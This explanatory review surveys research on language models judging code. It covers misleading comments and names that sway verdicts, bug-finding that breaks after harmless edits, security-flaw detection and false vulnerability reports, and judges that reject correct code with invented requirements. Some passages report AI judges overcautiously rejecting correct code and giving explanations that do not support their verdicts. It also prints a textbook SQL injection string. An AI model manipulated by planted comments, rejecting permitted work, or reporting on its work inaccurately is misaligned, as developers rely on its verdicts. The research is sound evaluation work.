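| None | 36.7% | 86.5% | 15.2% | 61.7% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49.0% | 91.8% | 34.5% | 79.3% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 41.0% | 87.0% | 15.5% | 63.0% |
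| Comment implying a beginner | 32.7% | 80.1% | 11.5% | 52.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 21.5% | 59.8% | 13.7% | 43.2% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 44.2% | 84.8% | 25.0% | 70.8% |
| One function that never runs | 41.2% | 81.5% | 21.5% | 65.3% |

When a comment declared the code correct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on wrong Java programs fell from 84.8% to 65.5%, so it accepted more than twice as many of them. It also accepted more of the correct programs, and its overall accuracy on Java hardly changed, from about 73% to 72%. Llama 3.1 70B had rejected half of the correct Python programs without the comment, and its overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 71% with it. The comment mainly made these judges more lenient, without making them much worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but that leniency is still a failure for anyone who relies on the judge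 to stop bugs.

Random variable names also tended to make judges more lenient, even though a human reader would find `zhVMfD` harder to follow than `total_sum`. Moon and colleagues tested random names of different lengths in Python programs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. One-letter names made it slightly stricter. With names of two or more letters, it accepted more programs, both correct and incorrect, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication, but they did not test this.

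Padding the code with many unused functions had a similar effect. One unused function didn't shift verdicts in a consistent direction, but with eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate on Python rose from 36.5% to 53.4%.

A judge can still be misled by such cues when it has to work through concrete cases. The team asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases and evaluate the code against them without running anything. Under this prompt, the "correct code" comment raised false acceptances by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 11.7 under the ordinary prompt, and random names added 7.4 points. The judge also rejected 36% of the unaltered correct programs, up from 20%, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

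Notes outside the code can also sway a judge. Zhao and colleagues gave judges two programs to compare and attached notes to each, such as a claim that it was a "refined revision" or came from a well-known model. The judges' accuracy improved when the notes made the correct program look better and fell, sometimes sharply, when they made the wrong one look better.

These experiments change one thing at a time, so they are good evidence that surface cues cause some false acceptances. But surface cues can't explain all of them. Even with every comment removed and the original names in place, GPT-4o accepted between 37% and 43% of the wrong programs in the four languages other than Go. The six judges that Moon and colleagues tested are old by now, and none was trained to reason at length.

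### Losing a bug after a harmless edit

Haroon and colleagues tested whether a model that finds a bug has understood it. Whenever a model correctly named the line of a planted bug, they altered the program without changing its behaviour or the bug, then asked the same model again in a fresh conversation. This produced 750,013 tasks for ten models. In 78% of cases, the model failed to find the bug it had found before.

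Their N-queens solver shows what this looks like. The program fills the board one column at a time, from left to right. Before it places a queen, it checks the row to the left, the diagonal going up and to the left, and the diagonal going down and to the left. This is the last check, with the planted bug:

```python
for i, j in zip(range(row, n-1, 1),      # should be range(row, n, 1)
                range(col, -1, -1)):
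    if board[i][j] == 1:
        return False
```

On a 4-by-4 board, the puzzle has two solutions. Because the loop stops a row early, the checks also allow a third arrangement:

```
. . . Q
Q . . .
. . Q .
. Q . .
```

The queen in the second column stands on the bottom row. When the program tries a queen in the third column, it should check down the diagonal and find that queen, but the loop ends one step too soon. The program then reports the arrangement as valid even though the two queens attack each other.

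Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified the faulty line. The researchers then renamed the function `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens`, renamed `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment saying that the function checks how many queens are on the board. These edits did not change the loop, but the model now identified a different line, `result.append(list())`, as the bug and did not mention the loop. The paper shows only part of the program, and as printed, that line would add an empty list where a solution belongs. The model's second answer may therefore have had more basis than the researchers assumed.

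The wider results do not depend on this example. Dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect, did the most damage among the changes the team applied in both languages:

| Harmless change | Faults found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Dead code | 20.4% |

In one program that simulates a self-driving car, a planted bug shifted the car's vertical movement by one. After researchers added an unused function for logging sensor values, the model identified a call inside that function as the bug. In Java, merely reordering the functions cut accuracy by 83%.

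A fault's position mattered even without any edits. Of the faults that models located, 56% lay in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. If each quarter held equally many planted faults, models were about nine times as likely to find one in the first quarter as in the last. Haroon and colleagues suggest that models lose track of context in long inputs, which would also explain why reordering functions hurts performance. But they measured only the models' answers, which don't establish the cause.

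The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. A model that found a fault partly by luck would often miss it on a second run even if the program hadn't changed, and the team describes no such run. Some failures could also be counting errors, because the model had to give the right line number and added code shifts the numbering. Neither problem explains the whole result. Renaming variables moves no lines, yet models still missed most of the faults they had found before. Luck alone also wouldn't explain why, as the number of edits rose from one to eight, the share of faults found again fell from 42.9% to 29.3% in Python and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java.

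The experiment's prompt told the model that the code produced incorrect output, so the model never had to decide whether there was a bug. If it blamed a harmless line, a study that counts only verdicts would still record a success. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models often find bugs through features unrelated to the fault, but weaker evidence about how many bugs a judge would accept.

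### Do fluent bugs look likely to a model?

Language models learn to predict text, so it's natural to suspect that they trust code that reads like other code. Researchers measure how well a line fits a model's expectations by its average surprise, also called entropy:

- **Surprise of a line** = −(sum of log₂ of each token's probability) ÷ number of tokens

A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 contributes 5 bits. If a line has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32, its surprise is (1 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 2.7 bits.

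*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) applied this measure to 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, using a small statistical model that predicts each token from short sequences of neighbouring tokens. Buggy lines were more surprising than other lines. For fixes that removed at most two lines, the difference was about 1.7 bits, so a typical token in a buggy line was about a third as probable as one in another line. The lines also became less surprising once developers fixed the bugs. In the Netty project, for example, a programmer called `setSuccess` although the same file used `trySuccess` three times. The buggy line scored 5.96 bits and the corrected one 1.34.

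On average, real bugs were slightly surprising to a language model, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. In one exception, a developer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line resembled code elsewhere in the project, so its surprise score was low, and the correct line scored 5.75 bits higher. A reader who relied on familiarity would have trusted the buggy line over the correct one.

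Model-written bugs may be among these exceptions more often than human-written ones. A model writes code by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its mistakes also tend to have high probability under that model. This could be one reason Mahmud's judges missed natural bugs more often than they missed mutants.

Results for modern code models are mixed. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tested small models with largely searchable training data on one-line bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. The models favoured the fix when the study compared the least probable token in each version of a line, and also when it compared the most probable token. But when completing the code themselves, the models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix, especially if the bug had appeared in their training data. The results may disagree because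 each comparison depends on a single token, while writing a line requires a choice at every token. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that models completing bug-prone code wrote correct and buggy lines about equally often.

None of these three studies asked a model to judge code. A direct test would measure how likely each bug looks to a judge, then check whether the judge misses the likely-looking ones more often. In Moon and colleagues' study, random 24-letter names made judges more willing to accept a program, even though such names are about as improbable as code can get. That result counts against the simplest version of the idea. For now, fluency is a plausible explanation for some missed bugs, such as copy-and-paste mistakes, but it is untested for the rest.

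### When the judge shares the author's mistake

A model that misunderstands a task while writing code may misunderstand it the same way while judging. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, all unlabeled. On MBPP+, a version of the short Python tasks with stricter tests, they looked at pairs in which the judge's own program was wrong and the other was right. Large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B still preferred their own in roughly 50% to 75% of these pairs.

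That is well above chance. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory answers counted as a tie, so a judge picking at random each time would prefer its own program only 25% of the time. But these models were also the better judges overall. Across the 11 models, skill at writing correct code correlated closely with skill at judging it (r = 0.90). Strong models preferred their own programs mostly because those programs were better. They also favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before answering.

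Either a shared misreading or the difficulty of the tasks could explain this pattern. A strong model fails mostly on hard tasks, where any judge might choose wrongly. Difficulty might also explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's low accuracy when judging its own code in *CodeJudgeBench*. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally able judges on the same wrong programs, all written by one of the judges.

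*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which together contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Of the errors found by at least one of the two reviews, 52% were found by both when Claude did both reviews, compared with 37% to 46% when the reviewers were different models.

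However, the advantage may come from the second model's ability. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. The errors were also planted, so the experiment can't show whether Claude is especially likely to miss errors that come from its own misunderstandings. Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee different mistakes, either. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often.

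### When the code replaces the specification

A judge can also adopt the mistake in the code it is reading, whoever wrote that code. The clearest evidence comes from asking models to write tests for code that contains a bug. A useful test fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw the buggy version, only 2.98% of their tests did this. They also wrote many more tests that pass on the buggy version and fail on the fixed one than they did when shown the fixed version. Reasoning models tended to write more of these misguided tests than other models.

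*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* describes a Java function that compares two pieces of text. The correct version compares them character by character. The buggy version calls Java's `equals`, which can treat identical text as different when it is stored in two different types of object. The model treated this behaviour as intended and wrote a test that requires it. If a team then runs that test, the buggy code passes and appears to have been checked independently.

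The tests and the code now agree, so neither exposes the fault. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) compared tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code with tests they wrote independently of it. The tests written after seeing the code had a detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than the independent tests. The experiment varied whether the models saw the code first, so it shows that seeing the code causes the misunderstanding. It also suggests why Moon and colleagues' test-writing prompt helped so little, since their judge could see the code when it chose its test cases.

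Models can have trouble noticing their own mistakes afterwards. *Coding Triangle* (2025) asked models whether test cases were correct. The best model was about 90% accurate on official cases, but when models judged cases they had written, most of their misjudgments were calling a wrong case correct.

These results are about writing and checking tests, and a judge that only gives a verdict might behave differently. But checking whether a program is correct also requires working out what it should do. If the judge reads the code first or the specification is vague, it may infer the intended behavior from the code. Agents that review pull requests face a similar risk when the author's description of the change is misleading.

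### What the model computes before it answers

When a model accepts buggy code, it may never have detected the bug, or it may have detected something that its verdict did not reflect. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by examining hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token it reads. They subtract the average hidden state for wrong programs from the average for correct ones. The result is a direction, and a new program scores as more "correct" the further its hidden state lies along it.

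One example comes from a task that asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):    # should start at 0
        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the correct answer is 5 + 7 = 12, but this function looks at the odd positions and returns 1. In earlier work, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the hidden-state score ranked a correct solution above this one, while the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to the code did not. A model can therefore contain some information about correctness that doesn't reach its answer. But the hidden-state score was far from reliable, and at best it identified the correct program out of four in 41% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

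In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) then tested whether cleaner examples would make the models' internal signal of correctness clearer. Their earlier examples paired a reference solution with a model's failed attempt, and the two could differ in style as well as correctness. This time they also used mutants, which are programs with one deliberately added fault, and confirmed each fault with a test. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval and on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use outside libraries.

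| Wrong programs used to find the signal | Task | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | Separate new correct programs from their mutants | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Mutants | Pick the correct program from four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Models' failed attempts | Pick the correct program from four candidates | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The signal from mutants worked well for identifying other mutants, but on BigCodeBench it was worse than guessing (25%) at picking the correct program from independent candidates. Part of this drop came from reading the signal at an unsuitable layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation). When the researchers chose the layer using BigCodeBench, accuracy rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Adding reworded mutants with the same fault made almost no difference.

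For these small models, detecting that someone has altered a correct program is apparently a different problem from detecting that an independent program fails. That would be consistent with the gap between mutants and natural bugs in Mahmud's tests, but his judges were different, much stronger models.

A hidden-state signal can also reflect something other than the code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the hidden state at the end of the prompt already predicts whether the model's program will be correct, before the model writes it. That signal may partly measure how hard the task is. Four answers to the same task share the same difficulty, so the 56.7% must depend on something in the programs, although that could be style. A model also may not use all the information that researchers can read from its hidden states. To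 show that a judge had detected a bug and failed to report it, researchers would have to change the signal inside the model and see whether the verdict changed.

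## Do judges notice security flaws?

Judges flag many security flaws, but they also flag much of the code that developers have already repaired. When researchers pair a vulnerable function with its repaired version, current models usually give both the same verdict. Security flaws are hard to catch for a judge that accepts code because it looks right, since vulnerable code usually works as its users expect.

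### Code that works until someone attacks it

These two functions should return a customer's own orders for a given item:

```python
def find_orders(db, user, item):         # vulnerable
    query = f"SELECT id FROM orders WHERE owner = '{user}' AND item = '{item}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_orders(db, user, item):         # repaired
    query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE owner = ? AND item = ?"
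    return db.execute(query, (user, item)).fetchall()
```

The vulnerable version pastes the customer's search text into the database query. The repaired version sends the text separately, so the database never treats it as an instruction. Suppose Ana has ordered a lamp (order 1) and a desk (order 2), and Ben has ordered a lamp (order 3).

| Ana searches for | Vulnerable version returns | Repaired version returns |
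|---|---|---|
| `lamp` | 1 | 1 |
| `chair` | nothing | nothing |
| `x' OR 'a'='a` | 1, 2, 3 | nothing |

In the last row, the quotation mark after `x` ends the search text early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since `'a'='a'` is always true, Ana gets every order, including Ben's. Programmers call this SQL injection. Both versions pass a test suite made of ordinary searches like those in the first two rows.

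An ordinary bug may do little harm if the input that triggers it is rare, but a security flaw can be dangerous even then, because an attacker chooses the input. Security requirements are also often unwritten, because a specification describes what users should get and seldom lists what they must not be able to get. The danger can also depend on code elsewhere. This attack fails if every part of the program that calls `find_orders` first rejects text containing quotation marks, but a judge that sees only the function can't check whether they do.

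### A vulnerable function and its repair

PrimeVul, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues released in 2024, includes matched pairs drawn from real security fixes. Each pair contains a function with a known flaw and the same function after the fix. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, judged both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They combined PrimeVul's pairs with pairs from two other sources, for a total of 5,705 in C and C++, and tested seven models on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Each model saw one function at a time and judged three times whether it contained a security vulnerability. The majority verdict counted. The error rates below are calculated from the published shares of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

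| Judge | Vulnerable functions accepted | Repaired functions rejected | Both verdicts right | Both verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 21.6% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.9% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.7% | 71.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 48.7% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
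| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.4% | 73.0% | 8.2% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 missed the fewest flaws, but it also rejected 84% of the repaired functions. Its F1 score for vulnerable functions was 0.67, but a judge that flagged every function would get the same score. GPT-5.2 would rank first among these seven models by F1 alone.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model here, got both verdicts in a pair right about as often as coin tosses would. But it got both wrong in only 1.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for coin tosses. In about 80% of pairs, it gave the same verdict before and after the repair. When its two verdicts differed, they were both right about nine times in ten. When Qwen3-8B's verdicts differed, they were both right less than twice as often as they were both wrong.

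Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection that found that many functions in such collections are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Another study they cite found that 20% to 71% of the labels in datasets built from security fixes were inaccurate. Nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. Poor labels probably don't fully explain the models' results, because the same models also judged only 6% to 24% of pairs correctly on a set of 33 that researchers had curated by hand.

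On PrimeVul's own pairs, the seven models judged both functions correctly in 7% to 18% of cases, hardly better than GPT-4 in 2024. *TREAT* (2025) reports a much higher figure for GPT-4.1, which judged 90.8% of the pairs correctly. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro called both functions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs. The best result that Cichoń and Dmitruk found in earlier papers for a single model without special training was about 22%, so the GPT-4.1 figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

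The bias towards flagging also appears in other languages. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six general models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python. A catch counted only if the model named the right type of weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 8% of the flaws and rejected 43% of the harmless functions. The six models' false rejection rates ranged from 15% to 46%. The researchers' own security model had the lowest rate, at 9.7%, but they were promoting it, so that comparison needs independent confirmation.

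Cichoń and Dmitruk found, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, that models' hidden states contained information their verdicts did not reflect. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of open models. When the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function were nearly equal in length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable one as more suspicious 78% of the time. The verdicts of the six models they examined most closely did so only 50% to 57% of the time. But the classifier seems to have learned to recognize code that repairs add, such as an extra check. Its accuracy fell to about 55% when a repair removed code.

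### The type of flaw and the surrounding code

A judge has to guess less when it can see the whole project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, on real projects containing 265 known flaws. Both coding agents could search files and run commands.

| Flaw | Language | Number | Codex found | Claude Code found |
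|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory never released | C/C++ | 50 | 68% | 80% |
| Memory used after its release | C/C++ | 25 | 40% | 36% |
| Use of a pointer that leads nowhere | C/C++ | 35 | 63% | 46% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | Java | 49 | 76% | 90% |
| Injected system commands | Java | 11 | 18% | 45% |
| Injected script in a web page | Java | 28 | 50% | 64% |
| Injected program code | Java | 17 | 41% | 88% |
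| File or connection never closed | Java | 50 | 78% | 90% |

Overall, Codex found 62% of the flaws and Claude Code found 72%. Both often caught resources that a program fails to release but often missed memory that it uses after release. Their results on code injection differed so much that the type of flaw alone can't explain how well an agent does. Some groups of flaws are small. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included them.

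The agents missed many flaws because they failed to identify what the project's own functions did. In one case, a program reserved memory with `nlmsg_new` and returned early without releasing it. The file had more than 17,000 lines, and neither agent identified `nlmsg_new` as a function that reserves memory. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project, Codex's detection rate for memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

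Giving a judge more code doesn't always help, because the flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files. A single function may not include the information needed to tell whether the code is flawed, but that information can be hard to find in a large project. None of these tests gave the same judge the same flaws with different amounts of code, so the best amount remains unclear.

Li and colleagues also ran both agents on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which about 9 were false. Claude Code gave 131, of which about 103 were false. Codex labelled the warnings, including its own, as real or false, so the labels may have favoured it. People checked 621 labels across all the tools in the study and agreed with 94% of them.

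### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily remove false warnings. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes using more than 80 agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one running a stronger model, unanimously confirmed a vulnerability and rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10. Elsewhere, Agarwal writes that all 80 or more agents endorsed it.

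The supposed flaw was a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. An attacker exploits this flaw by sending a program many altered versions of an encrypted message and watching how it responds to each. If the responses reveal whether the padding (filler around the secret key inside the message) is still valid, the attacker can gradually work out the key.

Valid padding gives the program the real key only in the original message. In an altered message, it produces a wrong key, so decryption fails just as it does with invalid padding. The agents mistakenly reasoned that valid padding would give the program the real key and let decryption succeed, so an attacker could tell valid padding from invalid.

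Another agent, which started without the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the attacker would learn nothing. This quick experiment showed that the reviewers had reasoned incorrectly, and Agarwal then required such a test before reporting any security flaw.

Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they all dismissed an overflow because they believed triggering it would take a file of at least 174 MB. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent look for a smaller trigger. It found one of 4.8 KB, and the flaw later received an official identifier. The agents shared a mistaken assumption, so their agreement added little evidence. These are individual cases from one person's project, and Agarwal did not measure how many flaws the method missed.

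### The load on maintainers

Disproving a false report takes time. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that developers at the Chinese company Tencent spent an average of 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning from an automated code analyzer. About three quarters of the warnings they studied were false. Models can reduce this work as well as add to it. Combining them with conventional program analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings while keeping most of the real bugs.

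The best-documented case among volunteer projects is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026.

The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that the confirmed share had returned to 15% or 16% and that many other reports identified real bugs that weren't security flaws. Almost every report now involved AI. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison quoted in *26th May 2026*. If April's confirmed share still held, about six reports a week did not describe a vulnerability. Stenberg has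 since written that invented reports have practically disappeared and that the harder problem is the volume of good ones.

Even a strong model can report security flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's Mythos model scanned 178,000 lines of curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one and judged three false, as Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026).

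### Why discoveries don't give a detection rate

By late 2026, models were finding many real flaws in released software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2,290 of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most entries don't name any tool, so AI systems probably found more.

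These figures show that models can find real flaws, including in code that experts had examined for years. They don't show what share of flaws the models find. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws and 900 are real. It found 90% of the flaws if the software contains 1,000, but only 5% if it contains 18,000. Because nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed, Lbath and colleagues rate systems by the share of findings that are confirmed.

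The number of flaws found also depends on how much people search. If a model finds a certain flaw in 5% of its readings, 100 independent readings have a 99% chance of finding it at least once, but a judge that reads the code once will miss it 95% of the time. This is one reason models can discover thousands of flaws and still do badly on matched pairs. Another is that a discovery system can often search the whole project and run code to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

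Measuring a detection rate requires a known set of flaws, like the 265 that Li and colleagues used. Someone had already found all of those, and flaws that everyone has missed may be harder to detect. Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, including those neither search found. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the first found half of the second's flaws. This suggests that it also found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 200. The estimate is too low if both searches find the same easy flaws, and the flaws that Codex and Claude Code found overlapped substantially.

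## How often do judges reject correct code, and what reasons do they give?

Older judges reject between a quarter and three quarters of correct short Python functions when the prompt asks only for a yes or no, and most reject even more when it also asks for a corrected program. These figures come from a study Jin and Chen published in February 2026, in which they gave five models more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with its standard solution and a buggy one. Some newer judges reject far less correct code, but others still reject a great deal.

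### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen used three prompts, each containing the task description and one program. In one, they asked the judge only whether the code met the requirement. In another, they asked for the verdict followed by a short explanation. In the longest, they told the judge to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds), and asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

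The table gives the HumanEval results. Each cell lists the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation | Verdict, explanation, fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
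| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

The longest prompt made GPT-4o stricter and a worse judge overall. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, it led GPT-4o to reject 4 more of the 164 buggy functions, but also 77 more of the 164 correct ones. Pair accuracy fell from more than 70% to 27%, about what coin tosses would score. GPT-4o accepted no buggy functions, so its acceptances were still reliable, but its rejections were much less so, since 120 of the 284 were wrong.

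Across the five models and three collections, asking for an explanation but not a fix raised the false rejection rate in eight of the fifteen cases, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. Mistral's rate fell on all three collections. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised the rate in all fifteen cases compared with the verdict-only prompt.

However, the results varied between runs. When Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt for a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval functions, up from 36.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 25.0%, down from 34.1%, and its rates on all three collections were now slightly lower than with the verdict-only prompt. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, at 70.7%. The evidence that asking for a fix increases false rejection is therefore strong for GPT-4o and Llama, weaker for Claude and Mistral, and poor for Gemini.

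A false rejection can do more harm when another program acts on it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third revised it in response to the comments. The review step did not significantly change the average score on a set of real programming tasks. Imbue warns that a weaker fixing agent can damage correct code when it acts on review comments.

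### Twelve reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections into twelve categories by main complaint. Four categories made up 87% of the total. The last column of this table gives a made-up example of each complaint, applied to the plain counting function from the first section, which is correct.

| Complaint | Share | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
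| Wrong logic | 48.2% | The code doesn't count the numbers properly. |
| Invented requirement | 14.1% | The function must report an error for an empty list. |
| False boundary error | 13.2% | The function leaves out numbers equal to `hi`. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The function should return the numbers themselves. |
| Eight other reasons | 12.8% | The function is too slow for long lists. |

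Some complaints are false claims about what the code does. The judge may report logic or boundary errors that don't exist, or predict crashes that nothing in the code supports. Others come from misunderstanding the task. The judge may invent a requirement, misread one, insist that the code handle an extreme case the description doesn't mention, or assume that inputs have a stricter format than the description says.

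Judges rarely complained about speed, readability or decimal rounding, so telling them to ignore style and efficiency would prevent few of these false rejections. The remaining categories cover explanations too vague to classify by content and a few that fitted nowhere else.

"Wrong logic" was the most common complaint from every model, with 220 cases from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 527 from Llama 3.1 8B. These complaints describe the algorithm as wrong or missing a step, often without giving an input on which the program fails. Jin and Chen suggest making judges quote the requirement that the code breaks and trace a specific input to the wrong output, which would make false claims easier to expose. Deng and colleagues' results on contest problems show that 2026 models can often supply such an input when the bug is real.

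The shares give more weight to MBPP tasks and to the models that rejected the most code, because these contributed the most explanations. By the published rates, about three quarters of the explanations concern MBPP tasks, because MBPP is the largest collection and the judges rejected more of its solutions.

The judges that Mahmud and Crupi and colleagues tested gave similar reasons, such as invented requirements and features wrongly reported as missing.

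### Do the explanations support the verdicts?

Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check if each explanation agreed with its verdict, regardless of whether the verdict was right. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers and 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the judge rejected the code but gave a favourable explanation. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted the code but described faults in it. Most of Llama's and Mistral's contradictions were also of this second kind.

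A person who reads the explanations could catch these mistakes, but they account for few of GPT-4o's false rejections. The published rates imply that GPT-4o wrongly rejected nearly 1,100 programs under the two prompts that asked for explanations. At most about 57 of those rejections had an explanation that contradicted the verdict. In the other 95% or so, the explanation supported the wrong verdict, so an explanation that agrees with a rejection is poor evidence that the rejection is correct. GPT-4o also checked its own answers here, and Jin and Chen report no human check of its labels.

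GPT-4o also compared explanations with the recorded symptom (such as wrong output or a crash) and type of each bug. These are the results for the longest prompt, for buggy programs that the judges had correctly rejected:

| Judge | Right symptom, HumanEval | Right bug type, HumanEval | Right bug type, MBPP | Right bug type, QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.5% | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% |
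| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.7% | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 96.8% | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% |

Matching the symptom is easy, because most bugs in short functions produce wrong output and almost any complaint implies that. The bug type is more informative, but the categories can misrepresent a good explanation. One of Jin and Chen's examples is a function that counts the digits of a number. This reconstruction is based on the judge's explanation:

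```python
def count_Digit(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:      # should be n != 0
        n //= 10        # drop the last digit
        count += 1
    return count
```

The judge quoted the faulty condition and wrote that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0. A programmer could fix the bug from that sentence. But the explanation counted as a mismatch because the judge described the problem as missing logic, while the recorded bug type was a wrong value.

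The same explanation counted as right about the symptom, although it was only partly right. The judge said the loop would stop too early on all three test inputs, but it does so only for 12345, where it stops at 12 and returns 3 instead of 5. The other two inputs, 11223305 and 4123459, never become 12 as they lose digits. They shrink to 0 and stay there, so in this reconstruction the function never finishes.

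The bug-type figures may therefore understate how often judges found the fault, and the symptom figures overstate how well they understood its effects.

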